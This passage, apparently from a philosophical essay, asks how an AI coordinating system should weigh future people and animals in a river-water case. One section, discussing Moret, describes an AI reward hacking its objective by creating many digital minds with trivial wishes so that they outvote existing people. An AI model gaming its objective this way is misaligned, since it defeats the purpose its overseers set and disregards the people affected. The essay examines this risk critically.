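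Another approach is to change what counts as harm. Seana Shiffrin imagines a gold bar that falls from the sky and hits someone on the head. The victim ends up richer, but the blow still harms him. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that an act harms people if it causes them pain, disease or disability, even if it leaves them no worse off than they would have been without it. If the dirty river makes Ana ill, high draw harms her in this sense. But surgery also causes pain, and nobody objects to it when the patient needs it. Defenders of this approach must explain why Ana's existence does not make up for her illness the way a cure makes up for the pain of surgery.

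Axel Gosseries avoids the dispute over harm by arguing, as Unruh reports, that people can owe future people duties of distributive justice even where breaking those duties would harm nobody.

### Contracts with types of person

The test in T. M. Scanlon's contract theory, introduced earlier, is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits an act. Ana seems to have no grounds for rejecting one that permits high draw, because she would not exist without it. Kumar (2009), in *Wronging future people*, replies that moral principles do not deal with named individuals. When people work out what employers owe employees, for example, they consider the interests anyone would have in each role. People choosing a principle for the river would likewise consider the interests of someone who lives in the valley in 75 years. A person in that position could object to high draw, and whoever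 ends up in it is wronged if the farmers ignore the objection.

Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, argues that this does not fit Scanlon's theory. The objection cannot belong to the type, because a type of person has no life that could go badly. If it belongs to Ana, she must object that high draw is bad for people of her type. But Scanlon lets people object only for reasons of their own, and high draw was not bad for her. In the employer example, the role stands in for reasons that real employees have. If a particular employee's reasons differ, Martin thinks the employee's own reasons should decide. Katz has suggested a weaker reading, on which contractualism shows that high draw is wrong but not that it wrongs Ana. Martin regards that as a different theory, because Scanlon's subject is what people owe to each other.

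A designer can use Kumar's method to represent whoever lives in the valley later without accepting Scanlon's theory. The system then reaches the same verdict as it would under Parfit's view. The disagreement still matters if Ana later asks for compensation, because her claim is stronger if the farmers wronged her than if they acted wrongly without wronging her.

### Creating happy and miserable lives

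All these answers concern decisions that change which people will exist but not how many. When a decision also changes the number of people, the system needs to account for whether creating a life is good or bad in itself.

Most people believe there is a strong reason not to conceive a child who would live only briefly and in agony. Far fewer think that a couple ought to have a child because it would be happy. As Jan Narveson put it, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Philosophers call the difference between these two judgments the asymmetry.

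The idea that adding a happy person is neutral is surprisingly hard to turn into a rule. Greaves surveys the attempts in *Population axiology*. John Broome argues that neutrality cannot mean equal value. Suppose that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then a world with an extra person at a welfare of 5 is as good as the original, and so is a world with the same extra person at 100. The two larger worlds must be equally good, but the second is clearly better.

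It might instead mean that nobody can compare worlds with different people in them. On that view, a coordinating system could not rank any two plans for the river, since every plan changes who is born. It could not even rank a century of bliss above a century of torment if different people lived through each.

Other theories keep the comparison but restrict whose welfare counts. One version counts only people alive now, which gives the system no reason to prefer bliss to torment for people born later. Another counts only people who exist under every option, so adding a third plan can change the ranking of the first two. Suppose a child would exist under both high and medium draw, and would be better off under medium. Her welfare counts if these are the only options, but it stops counting if the system also considers evacuating the valley, because under that plan she would never be born.

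The asymmetry can also lead to a more extreme conclusion than its supporters want. David Benatar, whose view Baum discusses, holds that it is bad to create a life with harm in it but not good to create one with benefits. Every life contains some harm, so Benatar concludes that people should stop having children and humanity should die out. A system that counted all the suffering in new lives but none of the happiness would tend toward the same conclusion.

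### Ranking populations of different sizes

A theory that ranks outcomes with different numbers of people in them is called a population axiology. Let *n* be the number of people who ever live and *w* their average lifetime welfare, with zero as the level at which a life becomes worth living. The three best-known theories then value an outcome as follows:

- Total view: *n* × *w*
- Average view: *w*
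- Critical-level view: *n* × (*w* − *a*), where *a* is a fixed level above zero that a life must exceed before adding it makes the world better

The river case does not specify how many people there are, so this example uses a different valley to show how these views differ. Suppose a smaller reservoir would support 1,000 people at a welfare of 10 each, and a larger one would support 1,500 people at 7 each. For simplicity, these are the only people who will ever live, and the critical level is 2.

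| View | Smaller reservoir | Larger reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Average | 10 | 7 |
| Critical level | 8,000 | 7,500 |

The larger reservoir is better only on the total view. That view also leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. In his original statement, quoted in Ryberg's *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at a welfare of 100 have a total of 1 trillion, and eleven trillion people at 0.1 have a total of 1.1 trillion, so the second population is better on the total view.

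The conclusion also follows from steps that many people would accept without believing in the total view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets them out. For example, suppose there are 1,000 people at welfare level 10. Adding another 1,000 at level 4, with no effect on the first group, seems no worse, since the extra people have worthwhile lives and hurt nobody. Replacing this population with 2,000 people at level 8 is better on average and more equal. So 2,000 people at level 8 seem better than 1,000 at level 10. Repeating the process often enough leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

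The average view avoids this but has other strange results. Having a happy child can count as making the world worse merely because earlier generations were even happier. Adding people to hell would also count as an improvement, as long as they suffered slightly less than those already there.

Both the average and the critical-level views imply what Gustaf Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of 10, and the choice is between adding 1,000 people at 1 and adding 50 suffering people at −10. Adding the 1,000 lowers the average to 5.5, while adding the 50 lowers it only to about 9. With a critical level of 2, adding the 1,000 reduces the world's value by 1,000, and adding the 50 reduces it by 600. Both views therefore imply that it is better to add the 50 people who suffer. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought the name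 unfair, since someone who holds such a view would regret that these people existed, but he could not see how the view could be true.

A lower critical level makes this problem milder, but the theory then ranks huge populations whose lives are only just above that level over smaller, happier ones. Theodore Sider showed that a theory can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions if it gives the best-off people the most weight and each happy person after them a little less. But under that theory, if Jim has 100 units of welfare and Bob has 20, giving them 60 each makes the world worse. Sider offered the theory only to show that avoiding both conclusions was possible.

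Impossibility theorems by Arrhenius and others show that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. No ranking of populations can meet all of a set of conditions that each seem hard to deny, such as avoiding the repugnant conclusion, avoiding the sadistic conclusion and not preferring inequality for its own sake. Because this is a result in logic, neither a better theory nor a more intelligent AI will get round it. The theorems do not show that every ranking is equally bad, or which condition to give up.

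Every theorem in Greaves's survey assumes that the repugnant conclusion or something close to it is false, so the theorems don't constrain anyone willing to accept it. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer recommend accepting it, and argue that people's intuitions about such vast numbers are unreliable. Others question the assumption that enough tiny amounts of welfare add up to more than any large amount. A designer can't avoid the problem by asking only which option one ought to choose, instead of which outcome is better, because Arrhenius has proved similar results about choice.

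A designer can still limit where these paradoxes matter. Parfit (2004), in a postscript, suggests confining them to choices that change the number of people. Where the number is fixed, the total, average and critical-level views always rank the options in the same order. A system can therefore usually ignore the dispute when it chooses between water plans with similar numbers of births, but not when it decides how many people or digital minds there will be.

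### Discounting

Even a system that counts future people fully in principle may give them little weight in practice, because economists usually discount later gains and losses. At a yearly discount rate *r*, something that happens in *t* years has weight 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ. If the future residents have weight *k*, high draw scores 16 − 8*k* and medium draw scores 11 − *k*, so medium draw scores higher only if *k* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Over 75 years, *k* stays above that level only if the yearly rate is below about 0.45%.

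| Yearly rate | Weight after 75 years | High draw | Medium draw | Low draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.33 | 13.4 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.93 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| 0% | 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| −6% | 104 | −813 | −93 | 213 |

The two positive rates come from a dispute between two economists. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change discounted future welfare at 0.1% a year. William Nordhaus thought that too low and used 1.5%. The negative rate is the lowest in the studies of human behaviour that Baum cites. A system that took its rate from such studies could choose any of the three plans, depending on which study its designer picked.

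Several reasons to discount money do not apply here. Money can earn interest, and an extra pound usually matters less to richer people, but the figures in the river case already measure welfare, so they should take account of such things. The chance that nobody will live in the valley in 75 years is still a reason to discount. Stern's 0.1% was meant to allow for a similar risk, the extinction of humanity. If the chance of an empty valley were the only consideration, medium draw would still win as long as the probability that the valley is inhabited was above 5/7.

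Pure time preference gives a harm less weight simply because it happens later. The British philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and Moret takes it to be widely rejected among philosophers. Distance in time seems to matter no more than distance in space. Even at a discount rate of 1% a year, one person's pain today would count as much as the same pain in about 21,000 people a thousand years from now.

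The simplest argument for pure time preference is that people have it, and a system that serves people should respect their preferences. Stephen Marglin wrote in 1963 that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. But most of the evidence for this preference concerns how long people will wait for their own rewards. A farmer who would rather have £100 now than £110 next year is being impatient with his own money, which gives him no authority to discount what happens to Ana. If the farmers and the town do care less about later residents, the system has to decide whether to follow them, which is again the choice between direct and indirect inclusion.

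People also have stronger ties to their children than to distant descendants, and most moral theories let them act on these ties. That might justify some partiality, but it would depend on the relationship, not on when the person is born. The farmers have no closer tie to a stranger in the next valley than to a stranger born in their own valley 75 years from now.

The best argument for discounting is that a rate of zero may require too much sacrifice from people alive now. If giving up 1 unit of welfare today produced 0.01 a year forever, the gains would match the sacrifice after a century and exceed it from then on. With enough generations to come, people alive now would have to give up nearly everything they could spare. Economists such as Tjalling Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow took this argument seriously. But it is better to limit directly what any generation must give up, as Rawls's just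 savings principle does, than to pretend that later suffering matters less. A limit would also take account of how much each case demands. Medium draw leaves the farmers 6 better off than they are today, so it hardly requires an unbearable sacrifice from them.

### When a system can create those it counts

A powerful coordinating system's decisions may determine which beings come into existence. If those beings count, the system can change the result by creating them, a problem that does not arise with a town council.

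Moret, who wants a superintelligent AI to act on the extrapolated wishes of all sentient beings, compares two rules for including those who do not yet exist. Under one, the AI does whatever would best satisfy everyone it expects to exist after its action. The AI could satisfy this rule by creating huge numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and then granting those wishes. People and animals would hardly matter. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

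In the river case, with the future residents included, medium draw beats high draw by 10 to 8. Suppose the system can create digital minds that want only a cool place to run, that only high draw would supply enough cooling water, and that each mind would gain 0.1 from it. Creating 21 such minds would be enough to make high draw win. Creating a thousand would raise its score to 108, and the system could then disregard everyone else in the valley.

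Moret therefore prefers a different rule. At each moment, the AI acts on the wishes of the beings that exist then, and it includes new ones once they come into existence. Those who already exist therefore decide whether to create a mind. Because their extrapolated wishes would take account of how the rule works, Moret expects them to refuse to create a mass of trivial minds that would outvote them.

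This stops the AI from inventing supporters, but it gives people no say before they are born. Under Moret's rule, the only people who count today in the river case are the farmers and the town, so high draw wins by 16 to 11 unless they value each unit of later residents' welfare at more than 5/7 of a unit of their own. The system will begin to count Ana when she is born. That may be early enough if the river recovers as soon as people take less water, but it will be too late if pumping has let salt into the groundwater.

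The rule works better against the vast suffering that worries Moret most, since the AI can stop it once the victims exist and count, though only after they have begun to suffer. The rule is also in tension with Moret's claim that being in the future does not make an interest matter less, because it gives a harm that nobody can undo no weight of its own at the only time when the AI could prevent it.

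Baum describes the opposite risk. Suppose most people want to remain human, as opinion polls on enhancement technology suggest, while the technologically enhanced "posthumans" who might replace them would want to exist. A system that gives posthumans standing now could weigh their desire to exist against people's desire to stay as they are. But if people do stay as they are, no posthumans will ever exist to be disappointed. The neutral attitude to creating happy people seems right here, because a system should not create beings on the grounds that they would have voted to exist.

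A designer could combine the useful parts of both rules. Based on Kumar's approach, the system could count the interests of whoever will live in the valley in 75 years, without specifying who they are. The designer would set the weight of those interests in advance, from a forecast that the system cannot influence, so creating more residents or minds would not increase it. Ana's interests would count before the damage was done, and the 21 minds would not strengthen the case for high draw. Beings outside the forecast would start to count once they existed, as Moret proposes.

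That would still leave the system free to create miserable beings nobody had forecast. The designer could add the asymmetry as a safeguard, so that any suffering in the new lives counted against creating them but their happiness did not count in favour. This seems a sensible precaution for digital minds, since nobody is harmed if the system creates fewer of them. If the same rule applied to people, every expected birth in the valley would count slightly against a water plan, because some of the children will have terrible lives, and the system would begin to favour whichever plan led to the fewest children.

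## Finding out what is good for those who cannot say

The river case comes with figures for the harm from high draw, 40 to the fish and 8 to the future residents. A real coordinating system would have to estimate such figures without asking either group. It would need an account of what makes a life go well and evidence about how well these particular lives would go.

### What to measure

Philosophers usually follow Parfit in sorting accounts of welfare into three kinds. Hedonists hold that a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well if the being living it gets what it wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health and friendship, are good for a being whether or not it wants or enjoys them. Nussbaum's account, which lists what each creature needs, is close to the third kind.

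| Account | What a system would measure in trout | What it would forecast for future residents |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | Signs of distress or comfort | How they will feel day to day |
| Satisfied desire | What trout choose, and what they will give up for it | What they will want, and whether they will get it |
| Objective goods | Health, growth, room to migrate and spawn | Health, education, freedom, clean water |

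All three theories of well-being have well-known problems. Against hedonism, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, so they seem to care about more than how life feels. Against the desire theory, Parfit describes meeting a sick stranger on a train and wanting her to recover. If she recovers but you never hear of it, your desire is satisfied but your life seems no better. Objective-list theorists have to explain who decides what belongs on the list, and why an item on it is good for someone who gets nothing from it.

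The accounts often agree in practice. A trout in warm, shallow water is probably distressed (if it can feel), it tries to leave, and its health suffers. The accounts disagree when an option offers comfort and little else. Suppose the farmers offer to move the trout to a cool hatchery pond with plenty of food, in return for high draw. As before, each unit of fish welfare counts as 0.4 of a human unit, and the system includes only the farmers, the town and the fish, so medium draw scores 7.8. A hedonist who finds that pond trout are calm might put their loss at 2, which gives high draw 15.2. Someone who thinks a trout's good includes migrating and spawning in a river might put the loss at 30, which gives high draw only 4. The two could reach these different figures even if they agreed on every fact about how the trout behave.

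A designer can collect all three kinds of evidence and check whether they support the same decision. If they do, the theoretical dispute does not affect that decision.

### How doctors decide for patients

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. A surrogate, usually a relative, has to decide for the patient, and medicine and law offer two standards. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient, which requires some view of welfare.

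Surrogates are only moderately good at substituted judgment. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their systematic review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in hypothetical situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would appoint.

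*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports from the same review that surrogates correctly predicted which treatment patients would want in their current health 79% of the time, but only 58% of the time if the patient developed dementia. Even close relatives seem to predict poorly when the situation is very different from the life they have shared with the patient. The review also found that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which such discussions were associated with considerably better predictions.

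High accuracy can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted whether 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% of the predictions were right. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates' answers gave almost no sign that they knew which patients did not want it.

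Shalowitz and colleagues built a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

Some surrogates decide by what is good for the patient instead of predicting what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* said they would not use an algorithm that predicts patients' wishes, because they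 decided by the patient's best interests. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates believe they should respect their partner's wishes but cannot entirely put their own aside.

Substituted judgment makes sense only for someone who has, or once had, views about how to live. A Massachusetts court nonetheless applied it in 1977 to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a lifelong profound intellectual disability. The court asked what he would choose if he could understand his situation, including the fact that he normally could not, and it allowed his doctors to withhold chemotherapy. The most persuasive reason was that the treatment would frighten and hurt him without his knowing why, which is a reason about his interests that gains nothing from imagining what he would choose.

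A designer who asked what a trout would choose if it understood irrigation would have to make up the answer, as with the squirrel's extrapolated wishes, so only the best-interests standard applies to fish.

Future people fall between the two. Ana, the resident born under high draw, will have views of her own, but nobody can consult her record or her relatives. The success of Shalowitz and colleagues' rule is encouraging because it shows that facts about people in general can sometimes predict what someone wants as well as knowledge of the individual can. We can predict that Ana will want drinkable water without knowing her. It is much harder to predict whether she will enjoy fishing, and the decision itself may affect whether she does.

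### Asking animals with doors and weights

Scientists can learn something about what animals want by letting them choose. In a preference test, researchers give an animal two or more options, such as different temperatures or types of flooring, and record where it goes. The test shows which option the animal prefers, but not how strongly.

Consumer-demand experiments measure how strongly an animal wants something by increasing the work needed to get it, such as pressing a lever more times or pushing a heavier door. The extra work acts like a price rise for shoppers, who keep buying nearly as much bread when it becomes more expensive but soon give up luxuries.

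In 2001, Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough measured how hard mink on fur farms would work to reach different things. Sixteen mink could enter an empty compartment and others containing things such as a pool of water, a second nest, a raised platform, toys and a tunnel. The researchers gradually added weight to the doors, and the mink worked hardest to reach the pool. When the researchers shut them out of the pool for a day, the level of the stress hormone cortisol in their urine rose about as much as when they went without food. It did not rise in this way when they lost access to the empty compartment. The results are strong evidence against farmers' argument that mink bred in cages for generations would not miss swimming.

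However, an animal's choices are not always a good guide to its welfare. A trout may choose a baited hook and be harmed by it. Choices also depend on experience. In the 1970s Marian Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had always lived in cages chose the cage at first, but came to prefer the run after a few visits to it. A hen may also prefer one of two bad cages, and the test will not show that both are bad. An animal's willingness to push 1 kg for a swim also does not show how the swim compares with a farmer's income, which is a question of weighing interests between species.

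For the river, biologists could let trout choose between tanks at different temperatures, make them swim against a stronger current to reach the cooler one, and tag wild trout to see when they leave a warm stretch. The results would give the system a reasonable idea of how low the river can fall before the fish work hard to get away. They would not show how bad the warm water feels to the trout, or whether it feels like anything.

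Machine learning lets researchers analyse far more behaviour than they could watch themselves. In 2022 Elodie Briefer and colleagues used 7,414 calls from 411 pigs to train a neural network to tell calls made in good situations from calls made in bad ones, and it was right about 92% of the time. But the researchers had decided which situations were good, such as suckling, and which were bad, such as castration, and the network learned to recognise the sounds that go with each. A farmer could use it as an alarm, but it could not have shown that pigs dislike something the researchers had labelled as good.

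The same limit applies to newer systems. Google's DolphinGemma, announced in 2025, learned from recordings of wild dolphins to predict the likely next sound. A model can do this well without anyone knowing what the sounds mean. As of 2026, machine analysis can identify individual animals, spot changes in behaviour and find patterns that people miss. Linking a pattern to an animal's welfare still requires other evidence, such as a demand experiment or an injury that a vet can see.

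### What future people will need

Nobody can test the preferences of people who do not exist yet, so a system has to rely on what it can predict about almost anyone. The most cautious approach is to use basic needs. The United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland did this in 1987, when it defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs.

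Needs have an advantage over forecasts of desire, because desires adapt. People who grow up beside a dirty river may never miss a clean one. If the system measured only whether the later residents got what they wanted, it would miss part of the harm of high draw once everyone had forgotten what the river had been like. Illness from bad water is a harm even to people who are used to it. But much of what people value in a river, such as swimming or the sight of herons, goes beyond what they need, and a system that considered only needs would give it no weight.

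A second approach is to keep options open, so that later people can decide for themselves. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss made this a principle of fairness between generations in 1989. In simple cases, the value of keeping options open can be calculated. Suppose the system counts the farmers, the town and the future residents, and assigns equal probability to medium draw reducing the future residents' score by 1 or by 4. Medium draw then has a total score of either 10 or 7, an average of 8.5, while high and low draw both score 8. If the system must choose now, it should choose medium draw. If it can wait until biologists know the true figure, it can choose medium draw if the reduction is 1 and low draw if it is 4, for an average of 9. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay itself lowers the total score by less than 0.5.

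The system can't keep every option open, though. The valley cannot be both a marsh and a reservoir, and farmers who leave water in the river give up the crops it could have grown. Counting options doesn't help much, because being able to grow ten kinds of irrigated vegetable doesn't make up for losing a river. The designer has to judge which options later people are likely to care about. The safest approach is to give priority to whatever nobody can restore, such as groundwater free of salt.

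### Imaginary future generations

Researchers in Japan have tried giving future people a human proxy, an idea that comes from the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his collaborators. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested it with a game in which each group of three people played the role of one generation. Each group had ten minutes to choose between a selfish option, which paid its members more but left less for later groups, and a sustainable one. In some groups, one member represented future generations. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of the groups with such a representative chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of those without one.

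Later studies mostly found effects in the same direction, but often smaller ones. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, adapted the game for single players. Some players first imagined belonging to the next generation and made a request to the present one, then chose from their own position. According to Kuo and colleagues, this made them 15.8% more likely to choose sustainably. Kuo and colleagues also describe a study in Bangladesh in which imaginary future generations had a significant effect in rural areas but little effect in cities. In another study they describe, imaginary future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental groups.

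Kuo and colleagues' own experiment was an online survey in Taiwan with 950 valid responses. A randomly chosen half of the participants answered open questions that led them to imagine future generations, and then took on the role of one. The exercise made them 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax over a scheme without one. The tax was hypothetical, so agreeing to it cost them nothing.

People's choices also depend on whom they imagine benefiting. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies with more than 3,000 participants in total. Participants chose sustainably more often when they believed that future members of their own group would benefit. The groups in one study were Japan and China. Farmers might therefore do less for the valley's later residents if they pictured migrant workers' children rather than their own grandchildren.

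These experiments are good evidence that a proxy makes people take later generations more seriously when they choose, at least for the length of a meeting. They don't test whether the proxy is right about what future people want, because everybody in the game already knows that the next group would like more money. In the river case, the proxy would have to know whether Ana will care more about farm jobs or clean water, and nobody in the room could correct a mistake.

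### A language model as the proxy

In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) propose that generative AI could speak for nature and future generations in meetings. They want experts to scrutinise what it says, and they accept that a model does not understand the experiences it imitates. The article reports no test of the proposal.

For *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning*, Tran, Tirado Cortes and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists and used the results to instruct an AI agent to speak as a koala. In a workshop, they then asked 15 researchers in human-computer interaction to talk with the agent about planning for bushfires. Several participants thought its American accent made it seem like a generic chatbot. Others doubted that one koala could speak for a whole population, let alone for other species. Participants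 also asked where the agent's knowledge came from and how anyone could check it. Because the workshop was designed to study people's reactions to the agent, it could not establish whether anything the agent said was true of koalas.

When a person speaks for someone else, there is usually somebody who can confirm or correct the message. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) notes that typical cases of speaking by proxy have a clear "principal", the speaker whose assertion the proxy delivers. The koala agent had no principal. Its words came from the specialists, from the people who wrote its instructions, and from the text its model was trained on. If the specialists were right about how koalas respond to fire, the agent could usefully pass that on, but putting it in the first person makes it more vivid without adding evidence.

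Language models' answers are unreliable even when the models stand in for humans, but in that case researchers can measure the errors. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes studies that compared models' answers with those of real survey participants. Some found a close match, and others found systematic distortions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) reports that when Liu and colleagues gave several models the same description of a person, the models' responses differed significantly. If two models give different answers about what a 40-year-old teacher thinks, researchers can ask some teachers, but they can't use a survey to check answers about a trout.

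### Measured attitudes to animals

A model that represents animals' interests should at least not be biased against them. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) found that the text used to train language models reflects a tendency to deny that animals have minds.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested 17 models on 1,003 statements, such as a remark about how durable buffalo-hide boots are. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned using animals for fur more often than for meat, which matches Western opinion. When choosing whether to save one person or up to 100 dogs or pigs from drowning, they favoured the person more consistently than human adults did. But when a chimpanzee and a human had equal mental abilities and only one could get a life-saving medicine, all seven models in that test were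 neutral, while people favoured the human.

Whether these results show bias depends partly on one's ethics. Someone who sees nothing wrong with leather boots will not think a model is wrong to agree. But the models usually went along with prompts about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, and refused 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. This inconsistency is harder to defend, because the fact that people eat pigs does not make pigs suffer less than dogs.

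Models look worse when tested on what they do rather than what they say. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models book outings for customers who did not mention animals. An agent that chose at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Nine of the models did significantly worse, and the lowest scores were 19%. These scores overstate the models' indifference to animals, because the test made the harmful outing the closest match to each request. Nobody has yet tested how human travel agents would do. The models also seemed to follow publicity, which is more worrying in a proxy. They avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time and a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they tended to avoid an activity more often if a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned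 animal welfare. A proxy that followed publicity might neglect animals such as trout, whose welfare few people discuss.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) shows through a farm game how much a model's treatment of animals can depend on its instructions. Models drove tractors to bring in a harvest. When an animal was in the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually used a little fuel. Some instructions listed the model's conduct as a moral agent among the things that would be scored, but didn't mention animals. The table shows how often five of the models drove over the animal with and without that line.

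| Model | With the line about morality | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

All the models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls. The line about morality was easy to undermine. Adding four points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from about 4% to 39%. The models may have given the animals less weight because it was only a game, and some of their responses mentioned this. But a few pages about pumping schedules might similarly change how a model represents the interests of fish.

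Developers could instead train concern for animals into the model, but the effect may not last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that linked compassion for animals with good results. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage disappeared. The effect may last longer in larger models, but a developer would have to repeat the test after every update.

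### How to check a proxy

A proxy's claims are easiest to check when they predict something people can observe. If a model that represents the trout predicts that they will leave the lower river once the water reaches 20°C, biologists can tag some trout and find out. As with the stroke patients, the model should also have to predict their behaviour more accurately than a simple rule, such as "trout avoid warm water". A statement that the trout are grieving for their river can't be checked in this way, and the system should give it no weight, even if people find it moving.

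The proxy should also give the same answer when only irrelevant things change. A tester can keep the biological facts the same and vary the model, the order of the documents or the description of its job. She can also swap a trout for a lamprey with the same measured needs, to see whether the model favours the trout for its looks. Small differences can change which option wins. At a weight of 0.4, high draw would beat medium by 8 to 7.8 if new instructions cut the model's estimate of high draw's harm from 40 to 20.

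Researchers could test the method for representing future people on a past case. They could take a model trained only on text from 1951 or earlier, ask it to speak for the people who would live in a real valley 75 years later, and compare its answers with what those residents say now. An ordinary model would not work because its training text covers the years in between. Failure would be a good reason not to use the method, though success would not guarantee that it works for the next 75 years.

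These checks can show that a proxy is wrong about trout, but not which account of welfare is right. Even if a model predicted exactly how trout would behave in the hatchery pond, the designer would still have to decide whether a calm, well-fed trout that never migrates has lost anything.

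## How much each party's interests should weigh

A coordinating system needs a conversion rate to add fish welfare to human welfare, even when it has a reliable estimate of the harm to the fish. In the river case, one unit of fish welfare is the same share of what a trout can experience as one human unit is of what a person can. The designer has to choose a weight, *w*, to convert fish units into human units.

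This weight depends on how large a trout's interests are, and also on whether equally large interests count equally. Let *r* be the size of a trout's interests relative to a person's, and *s* the moral weight of a trout's interest relative to an equally large human one. Then

*w* = *r* × *s*

Someone who thinks trout feel much less than people, but that equal suffering matters equally, might set *r* at 0.3 and *s* at 1. Someone else might think that trout suffer as intensely as people but that their suffering matters less, and set *r* at 1 and *s* at 0.3. Both would give the system the same weight for trout, even though they disagree about how much trout suffer and how much that suffering matters.

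### Whether equal interests count equally

Under Singer's principle of equal consideration, *s* is 1 for every being that can feel. *Speciesist bias in AI* defends the principle but accepts that differences in capabilities and interests are very important for moral decisions. On Singer's view, these differences belong in *r*.

*Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) recounts a counterexample from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A mouse and a person are drowning with the same interests at stake, such as avoiding equally intense pain, and a rescuer can save only one of them. If *s* is 1 for both, the rescuer might as well toss a coin, which Kagan finds very hard to believe. Singer can answer that a real person almost always has more to lose than a mouse, and that readers who object to tossing a coin are probably still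 picturing a real person. This weakens the example, but some people will favour the person even when they take care to hold the stakes equal.

Kagan argues in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that animals have moral standing but a lower moral status than people. His 2016 lectures, *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, also rank animals relative to one another, so a dog's pain might count for more than an equal pain in a trout. He thinks equal status would have absurd results for the distribution of resources. If fairness favours those with worse lives, and even a lucky mouse has a poorer life than most people, people would owe mice a great deal. Crummett replies in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (2020) that similar reasoning would undermine Kagan's own view. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) denies that equal status is too demanding and rejects Kagan's claim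 that moral standing ultimately rests on agency.

A greater difficulty for the hierarchy is that, if status depends on mental capacities, people with severe cognitive disabilities seem to have less of it. Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, explores a way out that he calls modal personism, on which someone has a higher status because they *could* have been a person in the philosophical sense, even if they never will be. He isn't confident that anyone can defend this view adequately. It is hard to see why a capacity that someone has never had should make their pain count for more. There is also no obvious reason for a hierarchy of capacities to stop at humans, so the headaches of an AI with a richer mind than ours might matter more than equally bad human ones.

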